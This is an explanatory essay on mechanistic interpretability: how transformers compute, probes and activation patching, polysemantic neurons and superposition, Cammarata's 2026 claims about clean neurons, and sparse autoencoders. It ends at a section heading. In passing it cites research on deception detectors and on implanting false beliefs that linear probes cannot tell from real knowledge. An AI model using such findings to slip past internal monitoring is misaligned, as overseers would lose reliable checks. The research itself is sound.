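# What a language model's internal states are: the difficulty of identifying beliefs, goals and representations in neural networks

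## What is inside a language model, and the words used to describe it

A large language model is a neural network that, given any text, computes how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models further trained to hold a conversation. The companies that build them can read and change every number inside them, but, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts it, the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". Nobody can yet show, to general satisfaction, that a particular group of these numbers is the concept of a cat, the belief that Paris is in France, or a plan to end a line of verse on a certain word.

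Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. Philosophers of mind have taken an interest in it because they had already spent decades arguing about what makes a brain state a belief about one thing rather than another. Both groups study the processing by which a model gets from input to output. "Model cognition" is a convenient name for that processing when people describe it as something like thinking, and using the name doesn't require assuming that the model has a mind.

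Some of the disagreement is about words, but some of it matters. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) points out that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has war as its goal, though the concept of war could be active in both. Knowing which concepts are active is therefore not enough to tell whether a system is safe, and it is not obvious what else to look for.

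### One sentence on its way through a transformer

Most language models use a design called the transformer. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each of the five words here will usually be one token. One transformer, gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly in August 2025, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, 36 layers and 116.8 billion learned numbers, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

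A large learned table stores a list of numbers for each token, with 2,880 numbers per list in gpt-oss-120b. The list for "France" starts out the same whether the text is about capitals, wine or rugby. This is the starting point of the residual stream, which is the list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel because the layers pass their results to one another only through it, and it does no processing of its own.

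Each layer adds two things to the list. The first comes from attention. An attention layer has several "heads", and each head works out, for a given position, how much weight to give to the positions before it, then copies information over from them in those proportions. This is how anything about France can get from the position of "France" to the position of "is". The other addition comes from the feed-forward part of the layer (also called the MLP), which works on each position by itself. Leaving out some technical details, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) has the whole step as one line of arithmetic:

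*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *f*(*l*)

Here *h*(*l*) is the list at some position after layer *l*, *a*(*l*) is what attention adds there, and *f*(*l*) is what the feed-forward part adds. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position, that of "is", by another learned table to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If "Paris" has the highest probability, the software around the network will usually append it to the text and repeat the computation for the next token.

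Some recent models work differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a transformer that changes how each layer's output joins the stream, using a technique called manifold-constrained hyper-connections. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) explains that such a model has several parallel streams at each position, with learned mixing between them, so researchers have to adapt tools they built for a single stream.

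### Weights and activations

The numbers described so far are either weights or activations, and distinguishing them makes most of the later confusion easier to avoid. Weights are set by training and are the same for every prompt. They make up the tables and the attention and feed-forward parts. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. For the five tokens of the France prompt, gpt-oss-120b computes 5 × 2,880 × 36, or about 518,000, activations in the residual stream alone.

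The prompt does not contain the answer, so the fact that Paris is the capital of France must be in the weights somehow. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of how a weight could hold a fact. Suppose that one unit in a feed-forward layer becomes active when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, and that another unit represents being in San Francisco. A single large weight from the first unit to the second is then enough to store the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco, because activating the first unit also activates the second.

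Real models look much messier than that. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, gave two models of about 8 billion weights prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for the smallest set of layers that the list over "Angela Merkel" had to pass through for the model to answer "German". They skipped layers, filled the gaps with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, and checked whether the model still answered "German". For most facts, the smallest set had more than one layer, often with unneeded layers in between, and at least one other set, usually deeper in the network, also worked. If this is right, there is often no single place in the weights that we could call the model's knowledge of a fact, which matters for the question of what a belief would be.

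### Reading the numbers, and changing them

The smallest candidate for a meaningful part is the neuron, a single unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and puts out one number. Researchers often prefer to work with a direction, a fixed pattern across many activations that they treat as one quantity. A direction is a list of coefficients, one for each number in the residual stream. Multiplying each activation by its coefficient and adding the results gives the value of that quantity. Elhage and colleagues support this approach by pointing out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with all the weights that touch it, without changing the model's behavior. The 17th number in the stream therefore has no special status on its own, and whatever the stream carries may well lie along a combination of numbers. Researchers usually call a candidate unit of what a model represents a "feature".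 Most features in the literature are directions, though researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition.

Researchers can find out whether a direction has to do with a property such as grammatical number by using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from a model's activations. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is", so a competent model has to keep track of the plural subject despite the singular noun nearby. The researcher collects activations from many sentences whose subject is known to be singular or plural, trains the probe on some and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well on the test sentences, the activations carry information about number.

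A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have learned the task itself. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give an extreme case in which the probe is a whole language model, attached to an image-processing network and trained to write captions. Its fluent captions would be little evidence that the image network had any grasp of language. Many researchers therefore insist on linear probes, which can only measure a network's activations along a direction and apply a threshold. However, linear probes miss anything encoded in a more complicated way, and a highly nonlinear network may encode information that way.

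In an intervention, the researcher deliberately changes an activation and observes how the output changes. Millière and Buckner report an experiment in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations. The model then got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it had been using that information. Another common intervention is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another.

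Agarwal (*Relation Before Entity*, 2026) used patching on sentences like the one above in four fairly small open models. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of Japan is" and saves the list of numbers at one position and layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of France is" and pastes the saved list into the same place. If the model answers "Tokyo", the pasted numbers were enough to control the answer.

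The effect of pasting depends heavily on the word and the layer. Agarwal pooled eight kinds of prompts, including ones about countries, verb tenses, plurals and chemical symbols. In the early and middle layers, pasting over the country (or the equivalent word in other prompts) switched the answer 90 to 100% of the time, while pasting over the last word switched it about 2.4% of the time. In the late layers the pattern reversed, with 88 to 97% at the last word and only 2 to 4% at the country. The information about which country it is seems to stay at "France" through most of the layers and reach "is" late.

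In a further test, Agarwal took the saved list from the last word of a prompt about the *language* of *Japan* and pasted it into the prompt about the capital of France. At the best middle layer, the model answered with the language of the original country ("French") in 79 to 86% of cases and with the copied answer ("Japanese") in at most 11%. So at that depth, the numbers over the last word carried something like "language of", without a country attached. Agarwal also built directions by averaging the difference between prompts about different facts for the same country. Adding such a direction in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, one of the four models, switched what the model answered in 77% of cases, while adding a random direction almost never had an effect.

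This is a single-author workshop paper on fill-in-the-blank prompts, and we shouldn't expect the same layer numbers in a model a hundred times larger. But it shows more generally that information can be available in one place in a model well before it controls the output, which a probe alone could not have shown.

Interventions have weaknesses too. Quanta Magazine describes cases of "self-repair", in which researchers switch off one part of a network and other parts take over its function. An intervention that changes nothing therefore does not prove that the part was idle. An intervention that works shows that a state controls the output, but not what the state is about. When the late activations over "is" make the model print "Tokyo", they could stand for the city or just be the last stage of getting the word printed. Patching them into another run would give the same result in both cases.

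### Three vocabularies for one event

Suppose that at the word "is", the activation along some direction in a late layer becomes high, and the model then assigns most of the probability for the next word to "Paris". This can be described in at least three ways, and people who work on language models constantly switch between them, often within a paragraph.

The mechanical description uses only numbers and circuits, where a circuit is the part of the network that produces a given behaviour. For example, certain attention heads copy certain values from the fourth position to the fifth, the result has a large component along a particular direction, and the final table turns it into a high score for a particular token. Researchers find evidence for such descriptions by reading the numbers and intervening on them. In principle, a complete mechanical description would predict every output, but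 it would be enormous and would include words like "France" only as labels on tokens.

In the representational vocabulary, the state stands for Paris and can misrepresent it. This is the strict sense of "representation", which philosophers usually have in mind, though what a state must do to qualify is disputed. Machine-learning researchers often use the word more loosely. Millière and Buckner note that these researchers will apply it to almost any pattern of activations that correlates with something in the input or passes information between layers. A report that a model "represents" something can therefore be true in the loose sense without having been shown to be true in the strict sense.

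The strict reading in the case of Paris would be supported if the same state appeared when the text used the phrase "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" or its Japanese equivalent, and if changing that state altered the answers to other questions, such as which river runs through the city or what letter its name begins with. A state that only raised the probability of the token "Paris" would look more like preparation to output that word. Millière and Buckner describe a test that uses an error, in which a model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb. Researchers check whether a probe classifies the internal state as plural and, if it does, push the state towards singular to see whether the model then produces the correct verb. If it does, there is some reason to say that the model had the number of the subject wrong, and that this was why it got the verb wrong.

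Philosophers distinguish between the vehicle of a representation, which is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and its content, which is what it is about. On a paper map, the vehicle is the ink and the content is the terrain. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* shows how easily interpretability researchers confuse the two. Well-known papers in the field use "feature" both for things inside the network, which weights connect to one another, and for things in the world, such as whiskers or the colour red. Vehicle and content need different investigations. Researchers could establish whether an image classifier represents something with one neuron or with a direction across many, and still not know whether it represents dogs or only fluffy things.

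Psychological vocabulary, as in "the model *believes that* Paris is the capital of France", describes a whole claim rather than just a city, and also a stance towards that claim. Philosophers call such stances propositional attitudes. They include belief, desire, intention and supposition. Chalmers gives an example of why both the claim and the stance matter. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so knowing the active concepts is not enough. Even if we knew the full claim, the system could be taking it to be true, aiming to make it true, or merely supposing it for the sake of argument.

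When the prompt is instead "In this novel, the capital of France is Lyon. The president woke up in the capital, the city of", a good model will answer "Lyon". The answer fits the novel and gives no reason to think the model now believes that Lyon is the real capital. But the state that produced "Lyon" may look much like the one that produced "Paris" in a probe or a patching experiment. To justify saying that a model believes something, one would need evidence that some state affects what the model does in a wide range of situations, including when it answers a reworded question, draws inferences that depend on the fact, or takes actions that would make sense only if the fact were true. That state would also need to differ systematically from the states behind fiction, quotation and pretence.

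We usually infer what people believe and what they want together, from what they do. A man who carries an umbrella probably thinks it will rain, but only if he wants to stay dry. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this inference is harder for language models, because it is uncertain what drives they have, if any, and because in plain conversation there is hardly any difference between what a model says and what it does. Several combinations of belief and goal may therefore fit the same behaviour equally well, and the paper allows that there may be no fact of the matter about which is right. Goldstein and Levinstein take a related view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They think language models do have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require.

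Whether beliefs can be identified from activations alone, without looking at behaviour, depends partly on what a belief is. Representationalists think that believing something means having an internal representation with the right content and role, so it makes sense for them to look inside the model. For interpretationists, a system believes something if ascribing the belief best explains its behaviour, and its internal states provide at most hints. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that the usual practice of matching directions and circuits to beliefs and desires is too fragile to do without behavioural evidence. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false claims in models and checked both their behaviour and their internal states. Linear probes could not distinguish the most plausible of these claims from real knowledge.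 This is the kind of result one would expect if the models had come to believe the claims, but the probes may be detecting plausibility rather than belief.

Attitudes can also be dispositional or occurrent. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. This belief is dispositional, meaning that it is inactive but the right question will bring it out. An occurrent attitude is active now, such as when someone judges that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network the occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and the dispositional ones in the weights, though the match is only approximate.

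This is a good first approximation, but if Hochman and colleagues are right about how models retrieve facts, a dispositional belief might be less like a stored sentence and more like a tendency of the whole network to produce "Paris" when the question comes up. A fact that the user mentioned three pages earlier in the conversation doesn't fit either half of the scheme well. It is not in the weights, and it may play no part in producing the current word, but it remains in activations that attention heads can use later.

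Some researchers would rather not use the word "belief" for machines. Chalmers, who wants to build systems that log an AI's attitudes over time, is willing to replace "belief", "desire" and "credence" with "models", "goals" and "probabilities" where the original terms suggest too close a likeness to humans. This lets researchers proceed without first settling whether AI systems have minds. They need the same evidence with either set of terms, however. A researcher who says that a network has a goal still has to show that the state in question is a goal and not a prediction.

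### Four questions

Most disputes about the internal states of language models mainly concern one of four questions. All four arise even for the state at the word "is" that leads the model to predict "Paris".

- Which part of the network is the unit? It could be a neuron, a direction, a circuit spread over several layers, or an item on the list that a sparse autoencoder learns (a second network, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a long list). A single neuron that responds both to cats and to cars already makes trouble here.
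- What is the state about? It might stand for the city of Paris, for the word "Paris", or for nothing at all in the strict sense.
- What attitude does the model take to that content? It may believe that Paris is the capital, suppose it for the length of a story, or aim at getting the word onto the page.
- Who or what has the state? The obvious answer is the network. But a language model can produce the words of many characters, and the helpful Assistant that users talk to is one of them. If somebody asks for a speech by a man who is convinced that the capital of France is Lyon, there is a conviction in the speech, and it is tempting to say that it belongs to the character and not to the network. The Assistant is also a character, and it is not clear why its convictions should be any different.

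## The neuron that responds to cats and cars: when is it one concept?

The best-known dispute over whether a single neuron can be a unit of meaning is about InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014 to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Researchers call one of its neurons 4e:55, after its layer and number within that layer. It becomes highly active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

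*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) mostly argues that neurons are understandable. Neurons in early layers detect edges and curves, later ones detect floppy ears and wheels, and a neuron that looks mysterious usually turns out to have a simple explanation. The paper's exception is neuron 4e:55, which is activated by cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper calls neurons that respond to several unrelated things "polysemantic".

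The paper rejected the obvious explanation, that the neuron detects some property cats and cars share, on the basis of feature visualization. This method starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them to make the neuron more active. The resulting images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and the researchers could see no subtle common feature. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if the neuron gets its input partly from cat-face units in earlier layers, whiskers will show up in the image whatever the neuron itself is for. The method also relies on a person to notice any common property in the images.

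*Curve Detectors*, from the same project, tested more carefully for second functions. It classified the contents of images that activated a curve neuron to different degrees. Weak activations often came from edges and angles. The paper counted these as a natural extension of detecting curves and concluded that any second function would have to be rare. That seems right, but it relies on a judgement that angles are similar enough to curves to belong to the same function, while cars are too different from cats.

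Neuron 4e:55 is from an old image classifier, but it became the standard illustration of polysemanticity in discussions of language models too. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, which explained Anthropic's 2023 work on a small language model to lay readers, used this neuron to introduce the problem. Language models seemed to have the same problem to a greater degree. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 finding of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron, on average, in a small language model. The case for polysemantic neurons in language models therefore never rested on 4e:55 alone, though that neuron strongly influenced how people read the rest of the evidence.

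### Superposition

A neuron is called polysemantic when people look at what activates it and can't see what the items have in common. Superposition is a theory that would explain this observation. According to this theory, a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them along overlapping directions.

For example, a network with two neurons could represent five features as directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, even though only two directions can be at right angles. Suppose the network reads each feature by measuring the activations along its direction. When one feature is fully active, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the other two are about −0.81. A threshold of 0.5 removes all the false readings.

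However, the readings become unreliable when two features are present at once. If the direction for "apple" lies between those for "dog" and "heart", 72 degrees from each, then for a picture of a dog and a heart the reading for "apple" is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, though there is no apple, and the reading for "dog" is only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The scheme therefore works only for features that rarely occur together, such as, presumably, cat faces and car fronts in photographs. It works better in larger networks, because two random directions across 1,000 neurons typically overlap by only about 0.03.

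A network that stored its features like this would have polysemantic neurons nearly everywhere. But polysemantic neurons don't require superposition. If a network has two neurons and two features, and the features' directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features, even though there was room for one each. Superposition may also exist outside the neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the feed-forward neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

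The distinction matters for what 4e:55 means. If the neuron is polysemantic because of superposition, it has little meaning on its own, much like the letter "a". The real units would be directions across many neurons, and researchers would need something like a sparse autoencoder to find them. *Zoom In* describes a direct example, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several neurons that mainly detected dogs.

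### "It's a V-shape neuron"

Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, withdrew the interpretation on 15 October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire that he presents as a working hypothesis, he argues that the field misread its main examples. *I Can See Everything*, a blog post that quotes the essay at length, includes his account of looking again at the cat and car images, which he had seen hundreds of times. This time he spent a few seconds wondering what one thing the neuron might be detecting, and it seemed obvious to him that it was a V shape.

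A cat's face narrows to the chin, and a car seen at an angle has a pointed front corner. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces to the shapes that activate it. A dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata also reports more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

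Head Topics notes a revision of 30 October in which Cammarata clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share a V shape. This concession is significant because a neuron that detects cats and cars should respond to a cat with a round face, whereas one that detects V shapes should not.

Cammarata's case against superposition doesn't depend on this one neuron, though. He now thinks the circuit with the dog neurons was ordinary generalization, since nothing later in the network reads out the combination that was supposed to represent the car. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. He then trained new versions of InceptionV1 with the same size and training data but more recent architectural improvements. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he estimates that 99 to 100% are in the improved version.

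Most tellingly, across a 300-fold range of network sizes, Cammarata found that smaller networks had neurons for coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, and that in larger networks this neuron split into several for specific kinds. If superposition were at work, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. The result is good evidence against superposition if his judgements of what is "coarse" and what is "unrelated" hold up, but he made those judgements after coming to favour the competing theory.

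He calls what remains recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

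Some evidence from the same network points the other way. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to its early layers and found curve detectors for orientations that no individual neuron seemed to cover. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into features that were each closer to representing a single concept. The cat and car neuron is in layer 4e, well after the layers Gorton studied, so these findings don't cover it. They do suggest that studying InceptionV1 one neuron at a time misses some of its features.

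### What the percentages count

Cammarata and his colleagues have made preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. They estimate that about 90% of its neuron "poles" have a single main function, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. Neurons in models like Qwen can take strongly negative as well as strongly positive values, and the audit treats each end separately. A neuron that responds to legal language at one end and to birds at the other could therefore have two clean poles, meaning that each end responds to one main thing. If the two ends of a neuron were independent, the audit's figure of 90% of poles would mean that about 81% of neurons have two clean poles, possibly with unrelated meanings. The audit did not measure whether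 a neuron has one meaning overall, so it does not support press reports that "90% of neurons have one meaning".

News reports compared the 90% figure with 1.7%, the share of neurons that a project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found interpretable by its most generous measure. But that project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and relied on automated explanations. As *I Can See Everything* points out, the two figures aren't directly comparable. In a fairer comparison reported by Hindustan Times, Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools, took a random 500 of its 307,200 neurons, and judged that about 70% have one main meaning.

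With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The network is also the same one as in 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different standard for what counts as one meaning, or both. It is hard to tell how much comes from each.

Better tools clearly account for some of it. A neuron in Qwen that responds to the Titanic also seemed to respond to unrelated text, until Cammarata noticed that in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The software had shown only the text before each activation. Another neuron fired on words with "pr", on seemingly random strings, and on some Bengali. The strings turned out to be encoded web addresses, and both the decoded addresses and the translated Bengali contained "pr" words.

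The share of neurons with one job also depends on the standard used, including how weak an activation must be before it is ignored, as Cammarata says in a note on the figures. At low strengths, the Titanic neuron also responds to sea voyages in general and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds to MAGA hats and to people around him. When Cammarata looks only at strong activations in some small samples, he finds that closer to 97% of neurons are not *arbitrary* mixtures. A neuron for steam engines and shipwrecks would pass that test but could still fail a test for having one meaning.

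IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that making sense of some of what a neuron does is much easier than guaranteeing a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different, and dangerous, when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Head Topics reports that he also thinks understanding a model means explaining how neurons connect into circuits, as well as what each one responds to.

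Cammarata's essay partly answers the complaint about definitions. He doesn't think it matters much whether a neuron counts as one thing or two related things; the important question is why those things share a neuron. In a passage quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he goes further and calls monosemanticity (having a single meaning) "almost the wrong question". He now thinks of a neuron less as a noun and more as a gate that lets some things through and keeps others out. This seems to merge two claims that are better kept separate. The first is that neurons combine things for reasons we can discover, which is a substantial claim and would remove much of the motivation for superposition. The second, stronger claim is that each neuron has one meaning, and Nanda's objection still applies to it.

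### Judging a neuron by what it does

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They concede that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on what one takes to be a single concept, so they look mainly at a neuron's role in the network. For each neuron in another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then group activations with similar causes and effects into "modes", even if the texts look different. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that matters far more than the others, but they say some are genuinely polysemantic.

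They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with what a model predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. These results show that short descriptions are useful, but they don't settle whether a neuron has one meaning. A judge given the description "cats' faces and the fronts of cars" would do very well at telling the images that activate 4e:55 from random photographs, even though the description names two different things.

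Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about password-cracking software and in one about who wrote the Gospels. It makes the token "John" more likely in both, for the program John the Ripper in the first and the evangelist in the second, so its effect on the output is the same even though its inputs make it look polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

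That is encouraging for people who want to work with neurons, but it raises a new problem about content. The John neuron has one meaning if we go by what it adds to the output, but it is a mixture if we go by which people or things it is about, because the program and the evangelist have only the name in common.

### "Cat or car", or "V-shape"?

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor made famous in the 1980s. Suppose a state in someone's head usually occurs when they see a horse, and sometimes when they see a cow on a dark night. We want to say that the state means *horse* and that the cow causes a mistake. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means *horse or cow on a dark night*, and it was correct both times. That theory leaves no room for error, and a state that can't be wrong isn't a representation in the strict sense.

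Suppose neuron 4e:55 fires at a V-shaped flame. This response is an error if the neuron represents "cat or car" but correct if it represents "V-shape", and the activation alone can't show which, because it is the same number in both cases.

New images can rule out some of the candidates. Here is what three readings predict:

| Image | "Cat or car" | "V-shape" | "Pointed cat or pointed car" |
|---|---|---|---|
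| Cat with a narrow face | high | high | high |
| Cat with a round face | high | low | low |
| V-shaped flame | low | high | low |
| Snail's shell | low | low | low |

The flames and the pool table count against the first and third readings, at least in their pure forms. The round-faced cat matters most after Cammarata's revision, because a neuron that still detects cats as such should respond to it. Pairs of images that differ in only one respect would be even better, such as a cat and the same cat with its chin digitally widened, or a cat's face and the same outline filled with brick. One could then fit the neuron's response as *aV* + *bC* + *cVC*, where *V* measures how V-shaped the outline is and *C* is 1 for a cat or car and 0 for anything else. A pure V-shape neuron would have *b* and *c* near zero, and a pure cat-or-car neuron would have *a* and *c* near zero. The whiskers in the 2020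 visualizations are some reason to expect that both *a* and *b* are nonzero.

Interventions can test the mechanism behind those numbers. If researchers switch off the earlier units that detect cat faces and the neuron still responds to flames, it must receive some input that depends on shape alone. They could also force the neuron, 4e:55, to be active while the network processes an image of a blank wall, and check which of the thousand output categories become more probable. If the scores for bullet trains and pool tables, which are both among the categories, rise along with those for cats and cars, later layers use the neuron as evidence of a V shape. If only the scores for cats and cars rise, the neuron responds to one property but later layers use it as evidence of another.

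That mixed result would be hard to interpret, and it doesn't help much to adopt the popular philosophical view that a state means whatever it has the function of detecting. For a trained network, that function would be whatever training shaped the neuron to do. Training rewarded InceptionV1 for labelling photographs correctly, and responding to V shapes might have helped it do so *because* many of the V shapes were cats and cars, so the neuron's function could be described either way. Philosophers have argued for decades over the same difficulty in deciding whether a frog's visual system detects flies or small dark moving things.

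Fodor's own solution suggests a more useful experiment. He proposed that errors depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. For example, cows on dark nights set off the *horse* state only because horses do. One could retrain InceptionV1 without pictures of cats or cars and see whether a neuron for V shapes still develops. If it does, the response to V shapes doesn't depend on cats and cars, and the "V-shape" reading is much better supported. Cammarata already retrains the network for other purposes, so this should be feasible, though matching neurons between two separately trained networks is not easy.

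Even with all these results, whether to count this as one concept would still be partly a choice. The reports differ slightly on what the common property is. Hindustan Times describes the neuron as identifying pointed objects, IBTimes UK mentions a V-shaped contour, and Cammarata groups it with neurons for poses. A printed letter V has the contour but no pose, and the tip of a needle is pointed but doesn't look much like a V, so testing the neuron on such images could distinguish these three descriptions. But we can't use images to determine whether "V-shape" is one concept or a list of V-shapes pointing up, down and sideways. We don't call a car neuron polysemantic for responding to both vans and hatchbacks, mainly because we already have the word "car".

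A network may group things in ways we have no word for. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a model with a direction that tracks entropy. To a researcher who never studied thermodynamics, the things that activate it would look unrelated. It is just as easy to see a shared concept where there is none, because almost any list has something in common if one looks long enough. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Colorado does get tornadoes, and both words end in "-ado". Either fact might explain why the two share a neuron, or neither might, and being able to think of an explanation isn't evidence that it is correct.

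## Sparse autoencoder features: is there one correct list of concepts?

Researchers who doubt that neurons are the right units usually look for directions in activation space instead. From 2023, their main tool for this was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the model they want to study. It learns a list of directions, often tens of thousands or even millions long. Many researchers hoped that this list would be the set of concepts the model itself uses.

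### How a sparse autoencoder works

The researcher first runs the model on a large amount of text and saves the activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. Call one of these saved lists of numbers *x*. The first part of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes a strength for every item on the autoencoder's list. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

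*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

Together these strengths are called the code, and the code is sparse if nearly all of them are zero. The second part, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that item's direction *d*ᵢ and adds up the results to get an approximation of *x*:

*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights *e*, the directions *d* and the constants *b* and *c* to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

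loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁|*d*₁| + *f*₂|*d*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active items, and the researcher chooses λ to set how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more items than there are numbers in *x* could copy *x*. The penalty includes the length of each direction, |*d*ᵢ|, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. A newer variant called TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero instead of using a penalty.

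This procedure doesn't specify which concepts to look for. Researchers label the items afterwards by reading text on which each one is active, or they have another language model do it. Anthropic calls the items "features". Other researchers call them "latents" and keep "feature" for whatever in the model a latent is supposed to match, which makes it easier to ask whether a latent matches anything.

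### The Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues achieved the best-known success with this method in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

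The text that most strongly activated one latent in the largest autoencoder almost always mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text, and Anthropic reports that it responded to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. So the latent seemed to track the bridge itself and not just the English words for it. In a separate post, Anthropic described how Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge when researchers turned up the latent's strength.

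The same latent also responded, more weakly, to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming a latent after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates this one is unrelated to the Golden Gate Bridge. Cammarata's Titanic neuron, which responds weakly to steam engines, raises the same question of how much weak activations should count.

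### Red, square and "red square"

An autoencoder may learn different features from the ones the model uses. Suppose, for example, that a model has only two activations, and represents "red" as the direction (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1). A red square then produces the activations (1, 1).

An autoencoder with one latent for "red" and one for "square" reconstructs the red-square activation (1, 1) perfectly, with each latent at strength 1, so the sum in the penalty is 2. Another autoencoder might have a single latent for "red square", with the unit-length direction (0.71, 0.71). It also reconstructs the activation perfectly, with that latent at strength √2, so its sum is about 1.41. The reconstruction errors are the same, so the second autoencoder has the lower loss.

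Whatever the particular numbers, the penalty for a compound direction is never larger than the total penalty for its parts, because a straight line between two points is never longer than a detour. But compounds need more latents. Three colours and three shapes need six latents if the autoencoder represents them separately, and nine if it has one for each combination. With a hundred of each, the numbers are 200 and 10,000. We should therefore expect more compounds as researchers train larger autoencoders, even if later layers of the model always use colour and shape separately.

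### Larger lists, and smaller pieces

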